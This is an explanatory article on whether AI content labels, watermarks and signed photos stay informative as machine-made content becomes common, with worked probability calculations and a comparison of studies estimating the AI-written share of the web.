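# Do AI content labels still work when most content is partly machine-made?

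## How AI labels, watermarks and signed photos work

AI content labelling tells people or software that a picture, recording or text came wholly or partly from an artificial intelligence system. The notice people see on a post is called an AI label. It often relies on a machine-readable mark, a signal in the file that software can detect. With related techniques, cameras and publishers attach evidence of origin to material so that people will accept it as genuine.

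Most of these systems are only a few years old. In 2021, Microsoft and other companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the main technical standard. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates now support the standard. Google introduced its hidden watermark, SynthID, in 2023, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using its current AI labels in May 2024. In those years, an AI label marked an item as unusual. Whether labels stay useful once AI content is common and most work is partly machine-made depends a good deal on how they work.

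### An AI image, from generator to feed

Suppose someone makes a picture in ChatGPT and posts it on Instagram. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two marks the company puts in the file before the user downloads it.

OpenAI marks its images in two ways. The first is provenance metadata, a record attached to the file of how it was made. OpenAI writes this record to the C2PA standard, also called Content Credentials, and signs it cryptographically. The record can include details such as which tool made the image and when, but OpenAI leaves out the user's identity and the prompt. The second is a SynthID watermark, a pattern of pixel changes that are too small to see but that a matching decoder can detect.

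OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks because they fail in different ways. Metadata is stored alongside the picture, so taking a screenshot, changing the file format or uploading the picture can remove it. A watermark is part of the picture itself and often survives a screenshot, but it holds much less information, and heavy cropping or compression can still destroy it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, recommends combining the two by putting a reference number in the watermark. If the metadata is lost, software can read the number, look up the stored record in a database and check whether the picture still matches it.

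When the user uploads the file, the visible "AI info" label can appear if Meta's software detects an industry-standard AI signal in the image or if the user discloses the use of AI, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. A detected signal leads to a platform label, and a disclosure leads to a creator label. If the metadata is gone, the platform can't read the watermark and the user doesn't disclose the use of AI, the picture appears in the feed without a label.

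Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 330 million labelled items on Instagram alone. Instagram displayed the label over a trillion times in that period, and people tapped it or otherwise acted on it about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 displays. Meta did not publish the most important figure, the number of AI-made items that went unlabelled.

Viewers can also check a file themselves. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes a tool that looks for SynthID in images, and OpenAI runs a public checking page. A positive result on OpenAI's page means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but a negative result means very little. OpenAI explains on its help pages that the picture may predate the marks, have lost them in editing, or come from another company's model, which the checker does not try to detect.

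### Text watermarks, fingerprints and detectors

Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust and plain text has nowhere to store metadata. OpenAI's method, textGrain, works by adjusting the choice of words. OpenAI applies it to ChatGPT's output in the EU to comply with the AI Act. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word) and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it gives "big" and "large" a 50% chance each. The watermarking system prepares two adjusted versions of those odds, one 80 to 20 in favour of "big" and the other 80 to 20 in favour of "large", and uses a secret key to choose between them at each step. The two versions average to 50–50, so the wording as a whole stays natural.

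Anyone who holds the key can later retrace those decisions and count how often the text uses the favoured word. In this made-up case, that would be about half the time in ordinary prose and about 80% of the time in watermarked prose. The difference could be luck over ten words, but not over several hundred. Detection is therefore weaker for short passages, which have too few words to count, and for code or exact factual answers, which leave the model little choice of wording. Paraphrase and translation also weaken it by replacing the words that hold the pattern. OpenAI tested its own detector in the 24 official EU languages, setting it to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. It caught 69.0% of watermarked samples in Spanish, the best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. The company could then improve detection in the weaker languages by strengthening the signal, but a detector that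 misses three in ten samples in its best language is a weak basis for a presumption.

Fingerprinting doesn't change the file. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the content and stores it in a database. Anyone who later finds a copy can compute its hash and look for a match. A "hard" hash matches only exact copies, while a "soft" hash also matches copies with small edits but occasionally produces false matches. For that reason, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review soft-hash matches, and they see fingerprints as a tool for forensic work rather than for public labels. A fingerprint helps only if someone has already stored the original's hash.

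Detectors such as Pangram use only the content itself, for instance its patterns of word choice, to estimate whether AI produced it. Nobody has to mark the content beforehand, so detectors are the only one of these tools that can work on output from a generator whose maker refuses to cooperate. The estimate depends on AI output differing from human work in some way that software can pick up.

### A photograph, from camera to reader

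The C2PA standard also works with cameras. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a photojournalist who covers an event with a camera that supports Content Credentials, edits the pictures and passes them to a photo editor before the news organisation publishes them.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a hard hash of the image. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash. The camera puts the hash in a record with statements such as the time of capture, then signs the record with a private key, a secret number held in the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that this private key produced the signature. A certificate ties the key to a product or company.

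If the photographer then brightens the image, the pixels change and the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard first checks the original, then notes the result, lists its own changes, and signs a new record with a new hash. The new record contains the old one, so a composite picture carries a branching history of its source images. This history can have gaps. If someone crops the image in a program that ignores the standard, no record of the crop exists, and the next signer implicitly vouches for it.

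Young and colleagues describe three checks that verification software makes at the reader's end. First, it looks for a signed record in the file. Second, it confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. Third, it hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the record. If all three checks pass, the reader may see a badge.

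A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this record, and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. This is valuable, but it doesn't show that the photo is real. The signer is usually a device or a program, since the core standard does not cover the identity of people, and the record contains whatever statements the signer put there. A camera will sign a photograph of actors staging a riot, or of a screen that displays an AI image. C2PA itself says that provenance alone cannot establish that content is true or accurate. The reader still has to trust the signer, and the cryptography can identify the signer only if nobody has stolen the key.

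### What people infer from a missing label

An AI label also affects how people see posts without one. If AI content is rare, and generators and platforms mark most of it, a person scrolling past an unmarked photograph can reasonably presume that it is authentic. Hardly anyone who builds these systems endorses that inference, and OpenAI explicitly warns against it. But labelling only some posts encourages it, and people scrolling through a feed have little time for a more careful judgement. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, worried that viewers would come to believe that only labelled content is AI-made.

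The presumption that unmarked content is real can fail when AI content stops being rare. A few unmarked fakes among many real photographs barely weaken it, but if labelling misses the same share of fakes in a feed that is half synthetic, unmarked fakes become common. Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to overtake authentic media eventually, but they offer no count.

Labelling can also fail because the marks go missing. This can happen by accident, since a screenshot or a file conversion easily strips metadata. Some people also avoid marks deliberately by running open-source models that add no watermark. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All*, an opinion piece on a photographers' site, describes a cottage industry of tools and tutorials for deleting credentials before upload.

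The line between AI-made and human-made can also blur until the label has no clear meaning. The same piece describes how, in 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" tag appeared on genuine pictures whose photographers had used AI to reduce noise or remove a speck of dust. The tag was correct in a sense, since they had used an AI tool, but the photographers protested and Meta changed the wording to the vaguer "AI info".

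Young and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker takes an authentic news photograph, makes a trivial change with an AI fill tool, and lets the tool sign the result. Every mark in the file is accurate, but a platform that reduces them to a simple AI label will lead people to dismiss a real event as fake. Young and colleagues propose displaying the original thumbnail and the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. Sturdier watermarks would not help. OpenAI says its signals do not show how much of a work its tools produced, so even a perfectly reliable mark would look the same on a retouched photograph and one generated entirely by AI.

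### Mark the synthetic, sign the real, or record everything

Marking synthetic output remains the default policy. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output, and the large platforms are tightening their own rules. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Instagram was giving creators more responsibility for labelling. Under the new rules, which also cover Facebook, realistic AI images, video and audio must carry a label, and Meta will limit the reach of posts it catches without one. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images are exempt, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Those exemptions somewhat ease the problem of labelling partly machine-made content, but Meta still has to find undisclosed posts before penalising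 them.

In 2024, Lisinska and Castro argued for voluntarily attaching provenance to all digital content, human or AI, through C2PA. They argued partly that origin is a poor guide to reliability, since people might reject an accurate report because of its AI label and trust a misleading one because a person wrote it. Their better argument was about incentives. Removing the warning from harmful content can hurt the people who then believe it, but removing the credentials from an honest photograph achieves very little, so it makes sense to label content whose makers want to keep the labels. Deceivers would then have a reason to forge credentials, but that is harder than removing a label by taking a screenshot.

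At the end of 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, predicted that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media" (Engadget, *Instagram chief*). He meant that camera makers would cryptographically sign images as people take them, creating a chain of custody. He reasoned that platforms will get worse at identifying AI content as AI gets better at imitating reality. That is a strong argument against relying on detectors, but a much weaker one against watermarks and metadata, which work the same way however realistic the picture is. Their problem is that people lose or remove them.

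Mosseri did not propose dropping AI labels. He wrote of "not just chasing fake", and TechRadar's *AI Slop won in 2025* noted that his platforms were still committed to marking AI content. It added that the plan would need a standard shared across platforms, and that nobody had explained how it would apply to writing or recorded sound. Engadget read the post as an admission of defeat that left Meta's problem to the camera makers. Meta has since adopted part of the idea. In May 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that Instagram would start to label photos and videos from Google's Pixel phones as camera-captured.

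When asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. But Young and colleagues expect that people may grow more sceptical of media without credentials as they see credentials more often. They worry about a bystander who films an atrocity on a phone that cannot sign the footage.

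## What a label tells a reader as the share of AI content grows: a calculation

Young and colleagues worry about the bystander because people draw conclusions from a missing mark. How strong those conclusions should be depends on how well the marking works and how much other content is AI-made. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, combines the two. It starts with how common a thing is, then adjusts for a piece of evidence according to how often that evidence appears when the thing is present and when it is absent.

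### Posts without a label

Suppose a feed has 3,000 posts and an AI share (the fraction of posts that are AI-made) of 5%. It then contains 150 AI posts and 2,850 authentic ones. If the platform labels one AI post in three and never labels an authentic post by mistake, it labels 50 AI posts and misses 100. That leaves 2,950 unlabelled posts, and a reader who picks one at random has a 3.4% chance of picking an AI post.

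If the AI share grows to 50% and the platform still labels one in three AI posts, it labels 500 of the 1,500 AI posts and misses 1,000. The unlabelled posts are then those 1,000 and the remaining 1,500 authentic posts, so an unlabelled post has a 40% chance of being AI-made. At an AI share of 90%, 1,800 AI posts and 300 authentic ones are unlabelled, and the chance rises to 86%.

Write p for the AI share and c for coverage, the fraction of AI content that carries a label. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is then

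p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)).

The numerator counts unlabeled AI posts, and the denominator counts all unlabeled posts. A coverage of one third is roughly what *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four platforms, found in a small sample gathered by keyword search.

Even at 5%, the labels added little reassurance because AI content was so rare. Without labelling, a random post in that feed would be authentic 95% of the time, and the labels raise this to 96.6% for posts without one.

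This is easier to see in odds. At an AI share of 5%, the odds that a post is AI-made are 1 to 19. At 50% they are even, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. Whatever the share, a missing label multiplies the odds by 1 − c, which is two thirds here. The missing label is therefore equally good evidence in all three feeds, but the odds before accounting for it are 171 times higher in the 90% feed than in the 5% feed.

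To keep the risk at 3.4%, the platform would have to cut its misses by the same factor. It would need to label about 96.5% of AI posts when half the posts are AI-made, and about 99.6% when nine in ten are. In the 90% feed, it could miss only about 10 of the 2,700 AI posts.

That target is very hard to meet, because a label appears only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives until upload and the platform reads it. If each step works 99% of the time, coverage is about 97%, which is barely enough at an AI share of 50% and far too low at 90%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for tracing images and video, notes that a watermark that survives may still go unread because one service may not recognise another's keys.

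It is still rational to count a missing label slightly in a post's favour. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) models the same problem for fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. In the model, a person who follows Bayes' rule believes an untagged headline more once some other headlines carry warnings, whatever they believed beforehand about the headline or the fact-checkers. David Rand, one of the researchers, called the inference "perfectly rational" in an interview with MIT News. But the adjustment is small. If a third of AI content is labelled, a missing label should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a post is AI-made from 50% to 40%, or from 90% to 86%, which is far too little to justify presuming that the post is real.

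### False labels and detectors

The calculation so far assumes that the platform never labels an authentic post by mistake, which is generous even for watermarks. A company may advertise that its watermark test wrongly flags 1% of unmarked content, but according to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), many such guarantees are averages over all the secret keys the company might have drawn. In practice, the company draws one key and uses it on everything, and the true rate for that key can be higher than 1%.

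Even a 1% error rate matters when AI content is rare. In the 5% feed, it would put false labels on about 28 authentic posts, alongside 50 correct labels, so only 64% of labelled posts would be AI-made. In the 90% feed, there would be 3 false labels and 900 correct ones. Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools display only high-confidence results. This keeps false labels down but leaves more AI-made posts unlabelled, a problem that grows with the AI share.

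Detectors make both kinds of error all the time. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI content that the detector flags, and specificity is the fraction of authentic content that it correctly leaves alone. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and run it on 10,000 items at an AI share of 5%. It flags 450 of the 500 AI items and, wrongly, 95 of the 9,500 authentic ones, so 450 of its 545 flags are right. The same count at other shares gives these results:

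| AI share | A flagged item is AI-made | An unflagged item is authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 52% |

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same pattern in screening tests. As a disease becomes more common, a positive result becomes more trustworthy and a negative one less so. Most warnings about AI detectors concern the top of the table, where AI content is rare. Jia and colleagues use the 1% row to show that an apparently accurate detector can produce more false allegations than correct ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes the same point about student essays, using a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. Its accusations are correct 16% of the time if 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time if half are.

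As the share of AI content grows, a smaller fraction of flags are false, which weakens the common complaint that detectors accuse innocent people. Each remaining human writer still runs the same risk of being flagged. But an all-clear becomes less reliable. At an AI share of 90%, this fairly good detector passes 1,890 items, and 900 of them are AI-made.

Real detectors can be much worse than the one in the table. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested the open version of the Pangram detector, set to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing online was AI-written. Nearly all of these flags must have been mistakes, and they clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The detector caught about 72.5%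 of fully AI-generated English text from benchmarks it had not been trained on.

With 72.5% sensitivity and a 4.5% false-positive rate, a flag is right only 46% of the time when the AI share is 5%, and an all-clear is right only 28% of the time when the share is 90%. The company's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 sampled old pages. That nearly eliminates false accusations on pages like these, but it doesn't make an all-clear more reliable. A detector with no false positives is mathematically equivalent to a labelling scheme whose coverage equals the detector's sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity and an AI share of 90%, an unflagged item would still be AI-made 47% of the time.

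Sensitivity may also fall over time, as Mosseri predicted, and there is a mathematical reason to take that seriously. Schnell imagines a perfect detector that uses the exact probabilities of a human and an AI writing any given text. Even this detector makes mistakes if some texts could come from either. When the two sources are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between their probability distributions, and that overlap grows as AI imitates human writing better. If the sensitivity of the detector in the table dropped from 90% to 60%, an all-clear at an AI share of 90% would be right 22% of the time.

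### Do labels need to be rare?

A common objection is that labels become pointless once everyone uses AI. The Financial Times' *Is the ‘Made by AI’ label pointless?* reports that some in the games industry make this argument, including Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games. Information theory offers a way to test it.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes/no question can have. If the answer is yes with probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A perfect label, with full coverage and no mistakes, removes all the uncertainty about whether an item is AI-made, so this formula also gives the average amount a reader learns from the label. That amount is 0.29 bits when 5% of items are AI-made, 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90%.

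A perfect label is most informative when half the content is AI-made, and it is more informative when the share is 90% than when it is 5%. The objection is therefore wrong as stated.

I suspect the intuition comes from thinking about one label at a time.

With perfect labelling, an AI label carries 4.3 bits of information when 5% of content is AI-made, but only 0.15 bits when 90% is. Over the same range, the information carried by the absence of a label rises from 0.07 bits per post to 3.3. Once AI content is the norm, most of the information readers get from the labelling system therefore comes from unlabelled posts.

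For the same reason, gaps in coverage greatly reduce the information labels provide. If the platform labels only a third of AI content, the average information falls to 0.08 bits at an AI share of 5%, 0.19 bits at 50% and 0.05 bits at 90%. These are 27%, 19% and 12% of what a perfect label would provide.

The objection is stronger when AI content is defined very broadly. On Steam, a large online games shop, about 11,000 games, or roughly 9% of the library, disclose generative AI. The disclosures range from coding assistance and marketing text to artwork and characters' voices. If any coding help counts, the share could approach 100%, and at 99% even a perfect label provides only 0.08 bits of information.

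Writing has the same problem. Schnell describes one writer who asks an AI to correct the grammar, another who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. Whether their texts count as AI-written depends on whether the definition is about ideas, structure or wording. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, AI wrote 100 outright, helped with 890 and had no part in the other 10. An "any AI" label provides 0.08 bits of information, a "wholly AI-written" label provides 0.47, and a label that distinguishes all three groups provides 0.55.

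Finer categories are harder to assign, though, at least for detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release. One, GPTZero, wrongly flagged about ten times as many essays when the researchers counted its "mixed" classifications as AI use and also accepted less confident results.

Bits measure how much a reader learns about an item's origin, regardless of the stakes. One label on a fake evacuation order could matter more than a million labels on cartoon cats. The calculation also holds only if people look at the labels. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, argues that people will stop noticing labels that appear everywhere, a claim that only evidence about people can settle.

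### Signing the authentic minority

If most content is AI-made, it may make more sense to mark the authentic content instead, as Mosseri proposed. In a set of 10,000 images with an AI share of 90%, 1,000 are authentic photographs. If cameras sign 10% of those photographs, and 0.1% of the 9,000 AI images carry a forged signature, there are 100 genuine signatures and 9 forged ones, so a signed image is authentic 92% of the time. AI labels would need to cover 99% of the AI images to make an unlabelled image equally trustworthy.

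Signing can therefore work with low adoption, whereas AI labels cannot once AI content dominates. If a platform labels AI content when most content is AI-made, the AI items it misses end up among the unlabeled ones and outnumber the authentic items there. If camera makers sign authentic photos instead, the number of unsigned photos matters little to someone looking at a signed one. The main risk is forgery, because so many AI images could carry a false signature. If 1% of them do, there are 90 forged signatures alongside the 100 genuine ones, and only 53% of signed images are authentic.

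| Authentic photos signed | AI images with forged signatures | A signed image is authentic | An unsigned image is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |

At 10% adoption, a missing signature barely changes the chance that an image is authentic, which is about 9% for an unsigned image and 10% for any image picked at random. This is fair to the bystander with an old phone, but the scheme helps with very few images because only 109 of the 10,000 are signed. The average information across all 10,000 is about 0.03 bits, less than the AI labels provide at one-third coverage.

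At 90% adoption the average rises to 0.38 bits, compared with 0.47 for a perfect mark. But a missing signature is now strong evidence against a photo, because only 100 of the 9,091 unsigned images are authentic. Someone who relied on signatures alone would be right to doubt the bystander's video, and the result would be the two-tier system that C2PA says it does not intend.

Signing is much less useful while AI content is rare. At an AI share of 5%, with 10% adoption and 0.1% forgery, a signature raises the chance that an image is authentic from 95% to 99.95%. The increase may matter in a courtroom, but few people scrolling through a feed need it.

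Organisations can mark both synthetic and authentic media. Young and colleagues recommend provenance for synthetic media and encourage organisations to explore it for authentic media too. Marking both also makes readers less likely to trust an item just because it has no label. In the model from Pennycook and colleagues, adding "verified" tags to true headlines entirely removes the extra belief in untagged ones, because a missing tag then means only that nobody has checked the headline.

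The cancellation is exact only if AI images and authentic photos are marked at the same rate. If a third of AI images have labels and a third of authentic photos have signatures, with no errors, the unmarked images contain the same mix as the whole feed. If a third of AI images have labels but only a tenth of authentic photos have signatures, an unmarked image at an AI share of 90% has about a 13% chance of being authentic, slightly above the base rate of 10%. It is less certain whether real readers would adjust in this way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which labelled both AI-generated and human-made faces, suggests that labelling both could make a missing label less ambiguous, but its researchers did not test how people judge content left unlabelled.

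### Who leaves the marks off

All these calculations assume that marks go missing at random, but the people with the most to hide can choose tools that leave no mark, as Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* notes. Ordinary creators also have a reason to avoid labels. In the economic model of *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), viewers value content less when it has an AI label, and the platform catches only some of the creators who hide their AI use, so creators can benefit from hiding it.

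This can make an unlabelled post more likely to be deceptive than the average post in the feed. In the earlier feed of 3,000 posts, half of them AI-made, suppose that 150 of the AI posts are deceptive and never carry a label. Deceptive posts are then 5% of the feed. If the platform labels 500 of the harmless AI posts, deceptive posts make up 6% of the unlabelled ones. If it labels all the harmless AI posts, coverage reaches 90%, and the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made drops from 40% to 9%. But all the unlabelled AI posts are now deceptive. A reader who trusts unlabelled posts more because labelling has improved is trusting a group in which deception is nearly twice as common as in the whole feed.

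Forgers are also selective, and few would bother to forge a camera signature on a picture of a sunset. Suppose that 0.1% of all AI images carry a forged signature, but 5% of AI-generated news photos do, and that cameras still sign 10% of genuine photos. If 90% of images are AI-generated, both overall and among news photos, a signed image would be authentic 92% of the time overall, but a signed news photo would be authentic only 18% of the time.

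The AI share is an average, and the share readers encounter depends on which sites they visit and what their feeds show them. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages at the web's most central sites and 27.5% at the least central. If labels covered one-third of such pages, an unlabelled page would have an 8% chance of containing AI text at the most central sites and a 20% chance at the least central. Recommendation systems could produce much larger gaps. If half of all users have feeds with an AI share of 5% and half have feeds with 95%, the average is 50%, and the formula gives a 40% chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made. The actual chance is 3.4% for the first group and 93% for the second. A reader could get a better estimate by starting from the AI share among posts of the same kind from similar accounts, but that share is usually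 unknown.

People also tend to ignore base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians often mistake the test's sensitivity for that figure. The equivalent mistake with AI labels is to judge an unlabelled picture by how good the labelling is while ignoring how much content is AI-made. Someone who learned to trust unlabelled pictures when 5% of them were AI-made could easily keep trusting them at 50%, because the pictures and labels would look the same.

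## How much content is machine-made: counts of web pages, video and music

Every calculation so far depends on the AI share, and estimates of it vary widely. For English web text alone, studies from 2026 put it at 10%, 33%, 35% and 50%. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Some sampled web pages of any age, while others sampled only new articles. They also differed on how much AI involvement a page needed to be counted as AI-made.

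### Pages already on the web

Visokay and colleagues did the largest count, using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular scans of the open web. The pages come from 71 snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They oversampled well-connected sites, then reweighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive.

An estimated 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was nearly 30% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

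*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and the same detector, the open version of Pangram. It found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026, less than a third of the English figure from Visokay and colleagues a month later.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted as a page. Visokay and colleagues removed menus, footers and other clutter, then dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of text left. Only 58% of the archive's captures passed. The Pew team describes no such minimum and gave the detector each page's full body text. Its sample can therefore include login screens and lists of links, which lower the AI share because they contain little prose that an AI could have written.

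Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this text extraction their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19% of English pages. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained, although they say the range "brackets" Pew's figure. The two teams also set the detector's cut-off differently. Pew's version flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages.

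### Correcting a count for detector errors

Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detector's errors, which the Pew team did not do. Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can use simple arithmetic to calculate the share of AI pages from the share it flags.

On English text, the open Pangram detector correctly flags 72.5% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. If 2,000 of 10,000 pages contained AI text, it would flag 1,450 of those and 360 human pages, for a total of 1,810, or 18.1% of all pages.

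Now suppose a researcher knows only the 18.1% and the two error rates. With no AI pages at all, the detector would still flag 4.5%. Each percentage point of pages that switches from human to AI raises the flagged share by 0.68 points, because the detector flags 72.5% of AI pages instead of 4.5%. The flagged share is 13.6 points above the 4.5% baseline, and 13.6 divided by 0.68 is 20, the true AI share in per cent. As a formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

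AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With these error rates, false alarms outnumber misses when the true share is below about 14%, so the raw figure is too high. Above that share, the raw figure is too low. The correction can't explain much of the gap with Pew. If Pew's detector had a 1% false-positive rate and the same 72.5% sensitivity, its 10% estimate would rise to about 13%.

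The detector's error rates are hard to measure. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false positive rate from the pages archived before 2022, separately for different languages, text lengths and types of site. They estimated the rate of missed pages from benchmark collections of known AI text, because nobody knows which of today's pages are AI-written. Including texts from the detector's training data would have raised its apparent sensitivity to 90% and lowered the estimated AI share by about a fifth.

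The detector caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, so each correct flag has to count as nearly three pages. Any error in that 36% directly affects the estimate. The estimate for pages with no English ranged from 13% to 18% under different assumptions.

The headline figure depends mostly on one detector, Pangram. A second detector, Binoculars, which judges how predictable a text is to a language model, was meant to provide an independent check on English pages. In recent snapshots it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged, far below its performance on benchmarks.

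A rise in flags after 2022 could mean more AI text or a detector that makes more mistakes on newer human pages, and these can't be distinguished using the web data alone. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates changed only once, after 2021, and their published range of 22.9 to 24.4% depends on that assumption. If the error rates are assumed not to have changed at all, the estimate is 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift from month to month, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%.

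The bottom of that range looks unlikely, because Pew Research Center also ran Pangram's commercial detector, which flags almost no old pages, on 62,370 pages from seven snapshots and saw a similar rise. Still, "about a quarter" is a safer estimate than 23.6%.

### New articles and new sites

Any snapshot of the web includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. When the Pew team looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the AI share rose from 10% to 35%. But only 10 to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a date, and those pages are not a random sample.

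*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new English web pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted by the first half of 2025. The researchers took pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025 and tested the longest paragraph of each, skipping pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

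Pew treats the two results as broadly in line, but they match exactly partly by luck, because they cover different periods. One figure covers pages that appeared in a few months of 2025, while the other covers everything dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when few people published AI text.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest of the four figures, with 49.9% of articles published in the first quarter of 2026 found to be primarily AI-generated. Graphite, a marketing agency, sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. In Graphite's own tests, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of old articles and missed fewer than 2% of AI ones on average. Correcting for those errors only changes the result to about 49.6%.

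The counts depend more on the sample than on the detectors. Graphite kept only articles and lists with a publication date and a piece of code that identifies them as articles. This excludes shop pages, home pages and other non-article pages, and it probably favours publishers seeking search traffic.

Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has barely moved since early 2025, when it was 49.6%. The share of all pages containing AI text can still rise while that figure stays flat. If 24 of 100 existing pages contain AI text and sites add 20 new ones, half of them AI-written, the total becomes 34 in 120, or 28%. The near doubling in the growth of AI text across the whole web over the same period is harder to explain. AI text may be spreading on kinds of pages that Graphite leaves out, or sites that use AI may be publishing more.

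*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites written mostly by machine and found many belonging to small businesses such as plumbers and heating contractors. It also compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured from established sites before and after ChatGPT's release. The median machine-written site had 2.3 times as many new pages after the release as before, while the median for other sites was 0.7 times.

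He and Govindan classified each site by scoring 15 of its pages with the detector Binoculars and examining the distribution of the scores. This is more reliable than scoring a single page, because a detector is rarely misled by 15 pages from the same source. The method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014. It estimated that 25% of sites first archived in the first half of 2025 were mostly machine-written, and 20.9% of those first archived from January to July 2026.

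That fall is probably not real. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 new sites with a commercial AI website builder, and their method missed every one. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Their figures are therefore lower bounds, and any apparent plateau could be due to the detector missing output from newer AI tools. This is less likely to explain Graphite's plateau, because its detectors still caught at least 95% of articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

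Newspapers use much less AI text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published online between June and September 2025, through the AI detector Pangram for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, about 9% combined. The combined figure was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, 28% for weather articles, and 31% for articles in languages other than English.

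| Study | What it sampled | What counts as AI | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages with enough text | Generated or edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages | Written or substantially edited | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited | July 2026 | 35% |
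| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Generated or assisted | Early 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Primarily generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites | Whole site mostly generated | January–July 2026 | At least 21% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles | Generated or mixed | Summer 2025 | 9% |

### Uploads and attention

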